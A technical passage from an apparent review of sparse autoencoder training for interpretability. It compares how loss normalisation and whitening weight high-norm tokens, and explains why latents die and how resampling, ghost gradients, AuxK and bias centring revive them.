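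The divisor can also vary between batches. If only one batch in ten contains the token of norm 100, that batch has about eleven times the variance of the others, so its ordinary tokens count for about an eleventh as much as those in other batches. The large token still dominates its own batch, but not training as a whole. If every batch contains several such tokens, the divisor barely changes and this benefit disappears.

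Using the length of the error without squaring it has a larger effect. At equal relative error, each token's share of the loss is proportional to its norm instead of its squared norm, so the large token's share falls from 91% to 9%. As activations get larger, the error and an L1 penalty also grow at the same rate, so their balance stays the same in every layer.

### Scaling each token to the same length

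Gao and colleagues subtract the average of an activation's own coordinates and then divide the activation by its norm. They do this before encoding and before computing the error, so the weight matrix is $G_t = I / \lVert x_t \rVert^2$, with $x_t$ the activation after the subtraction. The loss becomes the average relative error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}{\lVert x_t \rVert^2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t r_t$$

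They trained on 64-token pieces of text, so one activation in 64 came from the first position in a piece, where GPT-2 has its massive activations. Without the rescaling, these massive activations would have dominated the loss.

Delisle and Tan measured the effect on one of the resulting GPT-2 dictionaries. Its content FVU is 10.9 times its total FVU in the original units and 1.03 times in the normalised ones. If the error along PC1 is negligible, these ratios imply that PC1 holds 91% of the variance before normalisation and 3% after it. Leaving out first positions brings PC1's share in GPT-2's middle layer down to a similar 3.9%, so here normalisation reduces that share about as much as filtering does, without discarding any tokens.

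Normalising the input also stops the encoder's scores from growing with the token's norm. Under BatchTopK, high-norm tokens then lose their advantage in getting active latents. A relative loss divides each squared error by the token's squared norm but leaves the input unchanged, so it doesn't remove this advantage. That may be why it barely improved the probes in Naihin and Stambler's test.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, combine normalised inputs with a relative loss. For each token, they find the layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whose activation matters most for predicting the next token, and they train one TopK autoencoder on the activations from all these layers. They subtract each activation's coordinate mean $\mu$, divide by its standard deviation $\sigma$ across coordinates, and then divide the squared error by the squared norm of the result. But that norm is the same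 for every token:

$$\left\lVert \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{d} (h_k - \mu)^2 = d$$

(This ignores a tiny constant that they add to $\sigma$ for numerical stability.) The second division therefore changes only the overall scale, and tokens get the same weights as in Gao and colleagues' method.

When Zeng and colleagues put their reconstructions back into the model, its prediction error fell by 0.20 at $k = 64$, while reconstructions from an ordinary TopK autoencoder raised it by 0.10. The relative loss is unlikely to explain this difference, since they normalised the activations for the baselines too. They attribute the difference to the choice of layers, but that choice depends on the true next token, so information about the answer affects where they insert the reconstruction.

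Ge and colleagues also seem to normalise twice. They scale GPT-2's activations to a norm of $\sqrt{768}$ and then describe dividing the error by the variance across coordinates. For an activation of that norm with coordinate mean $m$, this variance is $1 - m^2$, which is nearly the same for all tokens unless $m$ is large. (Their printed formula has the reconstruction in the denominator, so the exact divisor is uncertain.)

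Scaling a token doesn't change the balance of directions within it. This matters in Qwen-2.5-7B, where at least 95% of an ordinary token's squared distance from the training mean lies along PC1. When Delisle and Tan normalised each token after subtracting that mean, content FVU rose from 0.323 to 0.474. Some of the increase may come from scoring in the original units, where high-norm tokens still count heavily even though they no longer do in training.

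### Scaling dimensions and principal directions

Dividing each coordinate $k$ by its standard deviation $s_k$ across tokens changes the loss to

$$\sum_k \frac{e_{t,k}^2}{s_k^2}$$

so an error of one standard deviation costs the same in every coordinate. This acts directly on massive activations, which occur in only a few coordinates. Suppose that a coordinate has a huge value on a fraction $p$ of tokens and is zero elsewhere. After centring and scaling, its square on those tokens is $(1-p)/p$, however large the original value was. If $p$ is one in 128, that comes to 127. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a token with two such coordinates has a squared norm only about 6% larger than an ordinary token's.

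Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation works less well when a dominant direction is spread over many coordinates. In the extreme case, PC1 has equal components in all coordinates and the remaining variance is the same in every direction, so the standard deviations are all equal and the method divides every coordinate by the same number. Delisle and Tan tested a method they call coordinate normalisation, but it works per token, subtracting each token's mean across coordinates and dividing by its norm.

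PCA whitening avoids the dependence on coordinate axes. It first rotates the centred activations onto their principal components $v_i$ and then divides each component by its standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{v_i^\top (x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance along $v_i$, and $\epsilon$ is a small floor that prevents division by nearly zero. If the loss compares whitened activations with whitened reconstructions and $\epsilon$ is zero, it becomes

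$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \frac{(v_i^\top e)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right] = \sum_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of variance unexplained along $v_i$. The ordinary loss is $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 f_i$, so whitening removes the variance weights entirely.

### A hundred tokens under each method

The differences are easy to compute for a set of 100 tokens in three dimensions:

- Two large tokens at $\pm(60, 80, 0)$, with norm 100.
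- Ninety common tokens at $\pm(4, -3, 0)$, with norm 5.
- Eight rare tokens at $\pm(0, 0, 5)$, also with norm 5.

Half of each group has a positive sign and half has a negative sign, so the mean is zero. The three groups lie along perpendicular directions, which are also the principal components. The table shows each group's share of the loss for an untrained autoencoder that always outputs the mean.

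| Method | Weight on the squared error | Large | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 89.1% | 10.0% | 0.9% |
| One fixed number | $1/C^2$ | 89.1% | 10.0% | 0.9% |
| Variance of the whole set | 1 / variance | 89.1% | 10.0% | 0.9% |
| Unsquared length | $1/\lVert e_t \rVert$ | 29.0% | 65.2% | 5.8% |
| Each token to norm one, or relative loss | $1/\lVert x_t \rVert^2$ | 2.0% | 90.0% | 8.0% |
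| Each dimension by its spread | $1/s_k^2$ | 59.1% | 7.5% | 33.3% |
| PCA whitening | $1/\sigma_i^2$ | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| PCA whitening, undone before the loss | 1 | 89.1% | 10.0% | 0.9% |

Dividing each dimension by its spread lowers the common tokens' share from 10% to 7.5%. The common tokens use the same two dimensions as the large tokens, and the large tokens account for most of the spread in those dimensions, so the division shrinks both groups together.

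### Whitening with the loss in the original units

The main published test of whitening, *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026), uses the method in the last row of the table. It feeds whitened activations to the autoencoder but converts the output back to the original units before computing the squared error.

They trained ReLU and TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with 500 million tokens, two dictionary widths and several sparsity settings. The listed settings give 12 ReLU pairs and 8 TopK pairs, each with one autoencoder trained with whitening and one without. They scored the autoencoders with SAEBench, a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders.

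| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictions preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Probe accuracy, best single latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Removing one class and sparing others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

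Probe accuracy rose by about 5.5 points with both kinds of autoencoder, while both reconstruction measures fell. The last two rows give scores for two tests of deleting a few latents. The first tests whether this removes a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and the second tests whether it removes information about only one class. Whitening raised the ReLU scores by 54% and 372%, respectively, but the differences for TopK were not statistically significant. Even with whitening, the ReLU autoencoders scored below the ordinary TopK ones on both tests.

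Another weakness of the ReLU comparison is that Sarawatula and Klindt used the same penalty coefficients with and without whitening, even though whitening changes the units in which the penalty applies. The two versions may therefore differ in L0, which could affect all five scores. TopK fixes the number of active latents, so its gain in probing is the more reliable result. Delisle and Tan also cite a 2026 study by Chanin, which found that several benchmark metrics were noisy and sometimes failed to track the recovery of known features.

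Sarawatula and Klindt write that their method "gives equal importance to all directions in the data". That would be true if they compared whitened vectors in the loss, but their squared error keeps the original variance weights. With an L1 penalty, weak directions may even be at a greater disadvantage than before. Suppose that a feature of size $a$ lies along $v_i$ and that its decoder direction has length one in whitened coordinates. A latent value $z$ then contributes $\sigma_i z$ in the original units, and the loss is

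$$(a - \sigma_i z)^2 + \lambda z$$

With whitening, the latent is worth using only if $a > \lambda/(2\sigma_i)$, so the cutoff for a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 is a hundred times as high as for one with a standard deviation of 10. Without whitening, the cutoff is $\lambda/2$ in every direction.

Under TopK, whitening changes which latents are active. Suppose a token has a component of 10 along a direction with standard deviation 50 and a component of 3 along a direction with standard deviation 1, and the encoder has one latent for each direction. If only one latent can be active, an ordinary encoder selects the first, which removes 100 from the squared error. In whitened units the components are 0.2 and 3, so the encoder selects the second, which removes only 9. This would explain why reconstruction gets worse even though the loss function hasn't changed.

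It may also explain the better probes. Many autoencoders start with each encoder row equal to its latent's decoder direction $d$. If they are equal in whitened coordinates, then in the original ones the encoder row is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1} d$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $d$ is the decoder direction in the original units. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups, uses the same formula. It gives little weight to directions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Training can move the encoder away from this starting point, so this remains a hypothesis. Still, probing improved while the squared error kept its weights, much as it did with Naihin and Stambler's cosine encoder.

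Sarawatula and Klindt explain the gain differently, through easier optimisation. They mixed two sparse signals in two dimensions and computed the sparsity of the recovered signals for about a million candidate dictionaries. Before whitening, the sparsest dictionaries often missed the true directions, and after whitening they matched them. The mathematics behind this is simple. If $x = Az$ and the entries of $z$ are uncorrelated with variance one, then $\Sigma = AA^\top$ and

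$$(\Sigma^{-1/2}A)(\Sigma^{-1/2}A)^\top = I$$

Whitening makes the true directions perpendicular when there are as many signals as dimensions. Language models are thought to have far more features than dimensions, in which case most features must still overlap after whitening. Sarawatula and Klindt leave the analysis of real activations to future work.

### Whitening compared with removing PC1

Delisle and Tan trained on whitened activations and converted the reconstructions back only for scoring, so whitening changes how their loss weights directions. The table compares content FVU for 64 active latents with the PC1 bypass, which here uses 63 latents and the PC1 value. The last column divides the total FVU with whitening by the total FVU without it.

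| Model | Standard | Each token normalised | Whitening | Bypass | Total FVU, whitening ÷ standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 1.13 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.221 | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.219 | 1.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.323 | 0.474 | 0.196 | 0.202 | 2.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198 | 0.195 | 0.200 | 0.195 | 1.12 |

In Qwen, whitening cut content FVU by 39.4% and bypass cut it by 37.6%. In the other three models, neither method reduced content FVU by more than 2%, and whitening slightly increased it in Gemma.

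The two methods probably perform so similarly in Qwen because whitening there does little except shrink PC1. Delisle and Tan set the floor $\epsilon$ to a ten-thousandth of the variance along PC1. The variances along the other 3,583 directions add up to only about twelve times the floor, so at most twelve of them can exceed it. Whitening divides the activations along all directions with variance far below the floor by nearly the same number, so their relative weights barely change. In Gemma-2-2B, the average variance along directions other than PC1 is slightly above the floor, so whitening reweights more of the space.

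The rise in Qwen's total FVU looks worse than it is. Content error accounts for only a quarter of the new total. The rest lies along PC1, where the whitened autoencoder misses only about 0.07% of the variance, but PC1 holds so much variance that this small error dominates the score. It has little effect on the language model's predictions. The model's prediction error is 2.465 nats with either whitening or bypass, compared with 2.505 for the standard autoencoder.

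Reweighting many directions may be unnecessary for making the most important latents recur between runs. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 4% to 86%. Removing 2 to 50 components gave shares between 74% and 90%, with no clear trend.

### Why rare concepts stay at a disadvantage

Scaling tokens to the same norm makes occurrences of a concept count more evenly, but doesn't change how many there are. In the set of 100 tokens, the common group's share is 11.25 times the rare group's both before and after token normalisation, because the common group has 11.25 times as many tokens.

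Whitening does make those two shares equal, but only because each group has a direction to itself. For an independent feature that fires with probability $p$ and size $a$ along $d$, the cost of leaving it out of a whitened dictionary is

$$p(1-p)\,a^2\; d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d$$

If no other feature contributes variance along $d$, the whitened mean squared error from omitting the feature is 1, however rare the feature is. But $\Sigma$ is the sum of all the features' contributions, so these errors, added over all features, equal the number of dimensions. When features far outnumber dimensions, most share their directions with many others, so whitening scales a rare feature and common features in similar directions by roughly the same amount.

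Whitening can have little effect on this imbalance. The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and the most frequent feature fired about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. If the directions are random, the variance is spread fairly evenly over the space. By the formula above, the most frequent feature would then still count about 15,000 times as much in the loss as the rarest after whitening, down from about 20,000.

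### Noise, lost norms and incomparable scores

Whitening amplifies directions that are mostly noise. If the 100 tokens had a fourth coordinate with random values of typical size 0.01, whitening without a floor would give that coordinate a quarter of the loss. A few active latents cannot reconstruct random values well, so whatever the dictionary learned, much of this error would remain. Sarawatula and Klindt acknowledge that their autoencoders may use capacity on noisy directions and suggest combining whitening with denoising.

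Estimating the variances adds more noise. The estimates for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, came from 32,768 activations. Even if every direction had the same true variance and the activations were independent, the estimates would range from about 0.54 to 1.6 times the true value. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the real errors are probably larger. A higher floor limits the effect of these errors, but it also makes the method less like whitening.

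Token normalisation amplifies activations close to the chosen centre. A token at a distance of 0.1 from the centre gets as much weight as one at a distance of 100, even if most of the short vector is noise. The method also removes the norm from the latents. To put a reconstruction back into the model, the user must multiply it by the token's saved norm, so one uncompressed number per token bypasses the autoencoder. Changing a latent by a fixed amount then has a hundred times the effect, in original units, on a token with a hundred times the norm.

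A user can absorb whitening into the encoder and decoder weights because it is the same linear transformation for every token. However, decoder directions that are perpendicular in whitened coordinates usually aren't perpendicular in the original ones. Tests that match latents by a cosine of at least 0.7 can therefore give different results in the two coordinate systems.

The choice of units also makes published scores hard to compare. Delisle and Tan scored two OpenAI GPT-2 dictionaries, and the smaller one has a total FVU of 0.177 in its own normalised units. Delisle and Tan's own GPT-2 autoencoders have a total FVU of 0.0044 in the original units, which makes the OpenAI dictionary look forty times worse. The content FVUs are much closer, at 0.182 for the OpenAI dictionary and 0.141 for Delisle and Tan's autoencoders. Some of that gap is expected because the OpenAI dictionary uses 32 active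 latents instead of 64 and comes from a later layer.

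## Dead latents and how to revive them

Changing the weights in the squared error can't help a latent that never fires. On a token with error $e$, an active latent $i$ gets a gradient of $-2\,(d_i^\top e)\,x_c$ on its encoder row and $-2\,z_i\,e$ on its decoder direction, where $z_i$ is the latent's value. Both gradients are zero when the latent is inactive, so a latent that is inactive on every token keeps the same weights, however much error it could remove if it fired. It can become active only if other parameters change. The bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ may shift its score above zero, or, under TopK, the values of the latents that outrank it may fall.

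Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no precautions, which made the reconstruction substantially worse. This percentage depends on how long a researcher waits before declaring a latent dead. Gao and colleagues waited 10 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues waited 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million activations. A latent that fires once in 20 million tokens would probably count as dead under Gao's threshold but almost certainly as alive under Bricken's.

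A live latent may also be useless. Bricken and colleagues found that one of their dictionaries had a large cluster of latents that fired about once in ten million activations, and almost none of these were interpretable.

### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues gave dead latents new weights, copied from activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
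2. Compute the loss on a random set of 819,200 activations.
3. Give each activation a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one activation according to these chances, scale it to length one and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Use the same direction for the encoder row, with a fifth of the average length of the live latents' rows. Set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
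6. Reset the optimiser's stored values for every weight and bias that changed. (The optimiser is Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square.)

Training ran for a million steps, so all four rounds fell in the first tenth. The new latent's encoder row has a small norm, so the latent fires only weakly at first, which limits how much it disturbs the rest of the dictionary.

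Resampling worked better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them fresh random weights. It still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

### Why one large activation can take nearly every draw

The loss in step 3 already contains a squared error, and the rule squares it again. If every activation has the same relative error $r$, and we ignore the L1 penalty, the chance of drawing activation $t$ is

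$$P(t) = \frac{\big(r \lVert x_t \rVert^2\big)^2}{\sum_s \big(r \lVert x_s \rVert^2\big)^2} = \frac{\lVert x_t \rVert^4}{\sum_s \lVert x_s \rVert^4}$$

so it grows with the fourth power of the norm. (The L1 penalty grows roughly in proportion to the norm, so on very large activations the squared error outweighs it.)

Suppose one of the 819,200 activations has norm 100 and the rest have norm 1. The fourth powers are 100 million for the large activation and 819,199 for the others combined, so the large one accounts for 99.2% of the draws. With 1,000 dead latents, about 992 would start with the same direction.

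They would also fire strongly. If the live encoder rows have an average length of one, each new latent takes a value of about 20 on the large activation, and together the 992 latents add nearly 20,000 to a vector of length 100. That would make the loss jump, though Bricken and colleagues don't say what caused the jumps they saw.

The effect depends on how well the autoencoder already reconstructs the large activation. If the relative squared error is 1% on the large activation and 20% on the rest, the large activation's share of the draws falls to 23%. If its error vector shrinks to length 1, its share falls to 0.003%. Resampling is therefore riskier early in training, which is when the schedule does it.

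All of this follows from the published rule, but no experiment has measured it. The original setting may not have had massive activations, because Bricken and colleagues trained on the 512 neurons inside the feed-forward block of a one-layer model, and these activations appear in the residual stream of deeper models. The problem arises when someone applies the rule to a residual stream without filtering or normalising first. Gao and colleagues resampled their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 four times, but had scaled every activation to length one, so the norm could not affect the draw.

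### Ghost gradients

Ghost gradients train dead latents without resetting their weights. Jermyn and Templeton introduced the method in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The autoencoder runs a second time using only the latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. The exponential always has a positive slope, so a latent with a negative score still gets a gradient. The method scales the output of this second pass to half the length of the main reconstruction error and measures the difference between the two. It then rescales that difference to the size of the ordinary squared error and adds it to the loss.

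This left very few dead latents, often none, but roughly doubled the compute. Anthropic's team considered the extra compute acceptable because more than half the latents in very large autoencoders could die even with resampling.

A month later, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. The method also helped a lot on one-layer models but little on larger ones. In March, after other changes to its training, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from several of its earlier interventions. The January and February posts now refer readers to that update for the team's revised view of the method.

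A later Anthropic training recipe, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, uses neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of latents are dead at the end of training. It raises the sparsity penalty gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. The death rate may not stay this low at larger scales, though, since most latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were dead.

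### AuxK

AuxK, which Gao and colleagues designed for TopK autoencoders, uses the same idea more cheaply. It trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. On each token the method does the following:

1. Compute the ordinary reconstruction and its error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
2. Among the latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, keep the $k_{\text{aux}}$ with the largest scores.
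3. Multiply their values by their decoder directions to get a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error.
4. Add the squared difference to the main loss with a small coefficient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

They usually set $\alpha$ to 1/32 and $k_{\text{aux}}$ to a power of two near half the activation's dimension, such as 512. Neither choice matters much. The auxiliary loss adds only about 10% more computation because the encoder has already computed the scores. At very large scale the loss occasionally produced an invalid number, and they then set the loss to zero for that step.

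In their main loss, Gao and colleagues divide by one constant that they compute before training. In the auxiliary loss they normalise each token separately, because the size of the error changes as training proceeds. Suppose that the divisor is the squared length of the token's own error. The gradient for a dead latent's encoder row then scales as

$$\frac{\lVert x_c \rVert\,\lVert e \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert x_c \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

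which is the same for every token with the same relative error. A single huge activation cannot take over the revival, as it can under resampling. An implementation that leaves out this division brings back a weight proportional to the squared norm.

Besides using AuxK, Gao and colleagues start each encoder row parallel to its latent's decoder direction, so that the latent initially detects the same direction it writes. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 2 million latents, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally declined.

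AuxK is still in use, and all of Naihin and Stambler's 2026 autoencoders include it. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death* (2026) tests AuxK on TopK autoencoders and ghost gradients on ReLU autoencoders. According to the same paper, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe a method for preventing dead latents by setting each encoder bias so that its latent fires at a chosen rate from the start.

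### Dead before the first training step

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Elana Simon, Etowah Adams and James Zou argue that revival methods often treat the wrong problem. In many models, most latents are dead before training begins.

They trained TopK autoencoders of the same design (8,192 latents, $k = 64$) on models of text, images, proteins and genomes. On GPT-2, almost no latents were dead at the end of training, while on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, 72% were. In the protein model ESM3, the rate ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

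The cause they identify is a large constant offset. It does no harm once $b_{\text{pre}}$ has absorbed it, but when $b_{\text{pre}}$ starts at zero, the offset goes straight into every latent's score. With $\mu$ as the mean activation, the score splits into two parts:

$$w_i^\top x = \underbrace{w_i^\top \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i^\top (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Suppose one input coordinate is always 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent starts with an encoder weight of +0.01 on that coordinate, its pre-activation is shifted by +10, and a weight of −0.01 shifts it by −10. If the encoder rows have length one, the combined contribution of the other coordinates has a standard deviation of about 1, so it almost never reaches 10 in either direction. The latent with the positive weight therefore fires on almost every input, and the one with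 the negative weight fires on almost none.

Unlike a massive activation, this offset is present on every token. Simon and colleagues measure its severity by

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}, \qquad \lVert \sigma \rVert^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $j$. In $d$ dimensions, the dot product of a random encoder row of length one with a fixed vector $v$ is close to a bell curve with standard deviation $\lVert v \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. The shifts of different latents therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert/\sqrt{d}$, and a typical latent's signal has a standard deviation of $\lVert \sigma \rVert/\sqrt{d}$.

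A latent with a negative shift survives if its signal exceeds that shift on at least one of $N$ tokens. The largest of $N$ signals is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $N = 100{,}000$, $C$ is about 4.26. The fraction of latents that can't survive is then

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = P\left(w_i^\top \mu < -\frac{C \lVert \sigma \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

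The dimension cancels. It also makes no difference whether the offset is 1,000 in one coordinate or about 316 in each of ten.

TopK sets a higher bar, because a latent must rank among the $k$ largest of $n$ scores on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, nearly the same latents win on every token, and the bar is the value that only $k$ of the $n$ shifts exceed:

$$P(\text{dead under TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

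With 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, $t_k$ is 2.42.

| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead under TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 8 | 29.7% | 97.0% |
| 20 | 41.6% | 98.6% |
| no limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes the latents that ReLU kills. The approximation for that column is tight only when $\gamma$ is above about 3, so the 3% is a rough estimate.

### How well γ predicts death

On synthetic activations, death rates always rose as $\gamma$ rose. Simon and colleagues then tested the formulas on 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. This agreement is fairly impressive because they didn't fit the formulas to these data.

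The formula overestimates how many latents die when the signal has heavier tails than a normal distribution. At layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. This was enough to keep alive some latents that the formula predicts will be dead. In layers like this, the prediction for ReLU was too high by 5 to 9%.

High-norm tokens can also hide the problem by inflating $\sigma$ more than $\mu$, which lowers $\gamma$ without changing which latents rank highest on an ordinary token. Simon and colleagues therefore normalise each token before measuring $\gamma$, but still train on the original activations. In the image model DINOv3-7B, normalisation multiplied $\gamma$ by a median of 5.3. Without it, layers with higher $\gamma$ appeared to have fewer dead latents.

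### Two routes back to life

Many of these latents can recover during training. Simon and colleagues separated two routes with synthetic activations at $\gamma = 20$.

Latents that had positive scores but fell outside the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps. At first, the values of the few live latents grow to reconstruct the mean. Once these latents have learned it, their values shrink, and others can enter the top $k$. The dead latents revived on the same schedule when the bias was frozen.

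Latents with permanently negative scores recovered slowly as the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ approached the mean $\mu$, and never recovered when the bias was frozen. The bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps when $\gamma$ was 5 or less. After 2 million steps, it had reached about 90% at $\gamma = 20$ but only 50 to 70% at $\gamma \geq 30$, where 75 to 90% of the latents stayed dead.

The bias learns the mean slowly for two reasons. First, an encoder weight's gradient contains the activation as a factor, so a small change in that weight has a large effect when the offset is large, while a change in the bias has no such multiplier. Second, the live latents therefore learn the mean before the bias does, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the latents, the bias learned 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, compared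 with 87% after a million steps of ordinary training.

Adam can be far too slow to move the bias to the mean activation. It moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so at the highest rate tested, 0.001, a bias entry could move by about 100 in 100,000 steps. AlphaFold3's mean activation has a length of about 80,000 in 384 dimensions. Even if that length were spread equally across all entries, each would have to move by about 4,100, so the bias could cover at most 2.4% of the distance. The measured figure was below 0.3%.

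Recovery thus depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. One layer of ESM3 has about the same $\gamma$ as AlphaFold3, around 15, and also starts with 98% of its latents dead, but its mean has a norm of only about 500. After the same amount of training, 83% of its latents were dead, compared with 98% for AlphaFold3.

### Why AuxK fails when the offset is large

AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents before it reconstructs the error. A latent with a negative score contributes nothing and gets no gradient, so AuxK cannot revive latents that the offset has switched off. AuxK also doesn't make the bias learn faster.

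It does prevent some new deaths. When the live latents shrink after learning the mean, some latents fall below zero and become stuck. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths cancel half of the gain from latents that enter the top $k$, and at $\gamma = 30$ they cancel nearly all of it. The total number of dead latents then barely changes, even though many individual latents die and revive.

During this period, AuxK gives a gradient to latents that score above zero but are not selected, which helps keep them from falling. This makes a large difference when $\gamma$ is between about 10 and 20. When $\gamma$ is above 30, most of the stuck latents have been dead from the start, and the rest fall too steeply for AuxK to stop them.

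At layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, an autoencoder without AuxK ended with about 75% of its latents dead. With AuxK, the dead share levelled off at about 25%. In the worst models, at least 75% of latents were dead even with AuxK.

Ghost gradients did not fix these deaths either, although their exponential function gives negative scores a gradient. Simon and colleagues suspect that this gradient is too small, since it shrinks exponentially as the score becomes more negative. The method scales the total output back up, but this wouldn't help the latents with the most negative scores much, because a latent with a score of −11 still contributes 22,000 times less than one with a score of −1.

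Resampling has a different weakness here. The procedure, as literally described, copies the whole activation, including the offset, into the new decoder direction. At $\gamma = 8$, a typical activation has a cosine of about 0.99 with the mean, so nearly every resampled latent would start out pointing along the mean.

### Starting the bias at the centre of the data

Setting $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the mean of the activations before training fixes this by removing the shift from every latent's score. It adds no computation when the autoencoder runs. Without any auxiliary loss, this mean-centring reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation from 83% to near zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3.

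Simon and colleagues also tested whether the revived latents were useful. They counted how many of 187 known biological properties of proteins had at least one latent in an ESM3 dictionary that detected them well (an $F_1$ score above 0.7, where 1 is perfect).

| Latents in the dictionary | Properties found, without centring | Properties found, with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
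| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents found 100 properties, compared with 73 for an uncentred one four times as large. However, only about 1,400 of the 8,192 uncentred latents were alive in a related run with $k = 64$, so the smaller centred dictionary may well have had more live latents. The 187 properties were also selected from 833, keeping only those that latents from another protein model had already detected at least moderately well.

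On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, where the true features are known, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent rose from 0.38 to 0.97. The reconstruction error fell by a factor of ten.

The choice of centre brings squared error back into the problem. The arithmetic mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the activations, so each activation pulls on it in proportion to its distance. The geometric median minimises the total unsquared distance:

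$$\mu_{\text{mean}} = \arg\min_m \sum_t \lVert x_t - m \rVert^2, \qquad \mu_{\text{median}} = \arg\min_m \sum_t \lVert x_t - m \rVert$$

Each activation pulls on the geometric median with the same strength, however far away it is. In 15 of the 19 models, the mean and the geometric median are nearly the same. In the other four, a few high-norm tokens shift the mean away from the ordinary tokens. The table gives the percentage of latents dead at initialisation in the layer where the choice of centre matters most.

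| Model | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (images) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (images) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (text) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (text) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four, centring on the mean was worse than not centring at all. A sample of 500 tokens is enough to estimate the median. Bricken et al. and Gao et al. had both initialised their bias at the geometric median, but later Anthropic recipes dropped the step.

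### When the variance lies in a few directions

For Evo1, a model trained on genomes, centring lowered the initial death rate from 96% to 73%, but 58% of the latents were still dead after training. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components account for 99% of its variance. On token after token, TopK selects latents that align with those components, and it never selects most of the others.

Simon and colleagues measure this concentration by the effective rank:

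$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance along principal component $i$, again after normalising each token. The effective rank equals $d$ when all components have the same variance and 1 when a single component has all the variance. For Evo1 it is about 3. Autoencoders trained on early layers of four other models, three protein models and one image model, also still had 20 to 26% dead latents after centring. In all five cases, the effective rank was below 2% of the number of dimensions.

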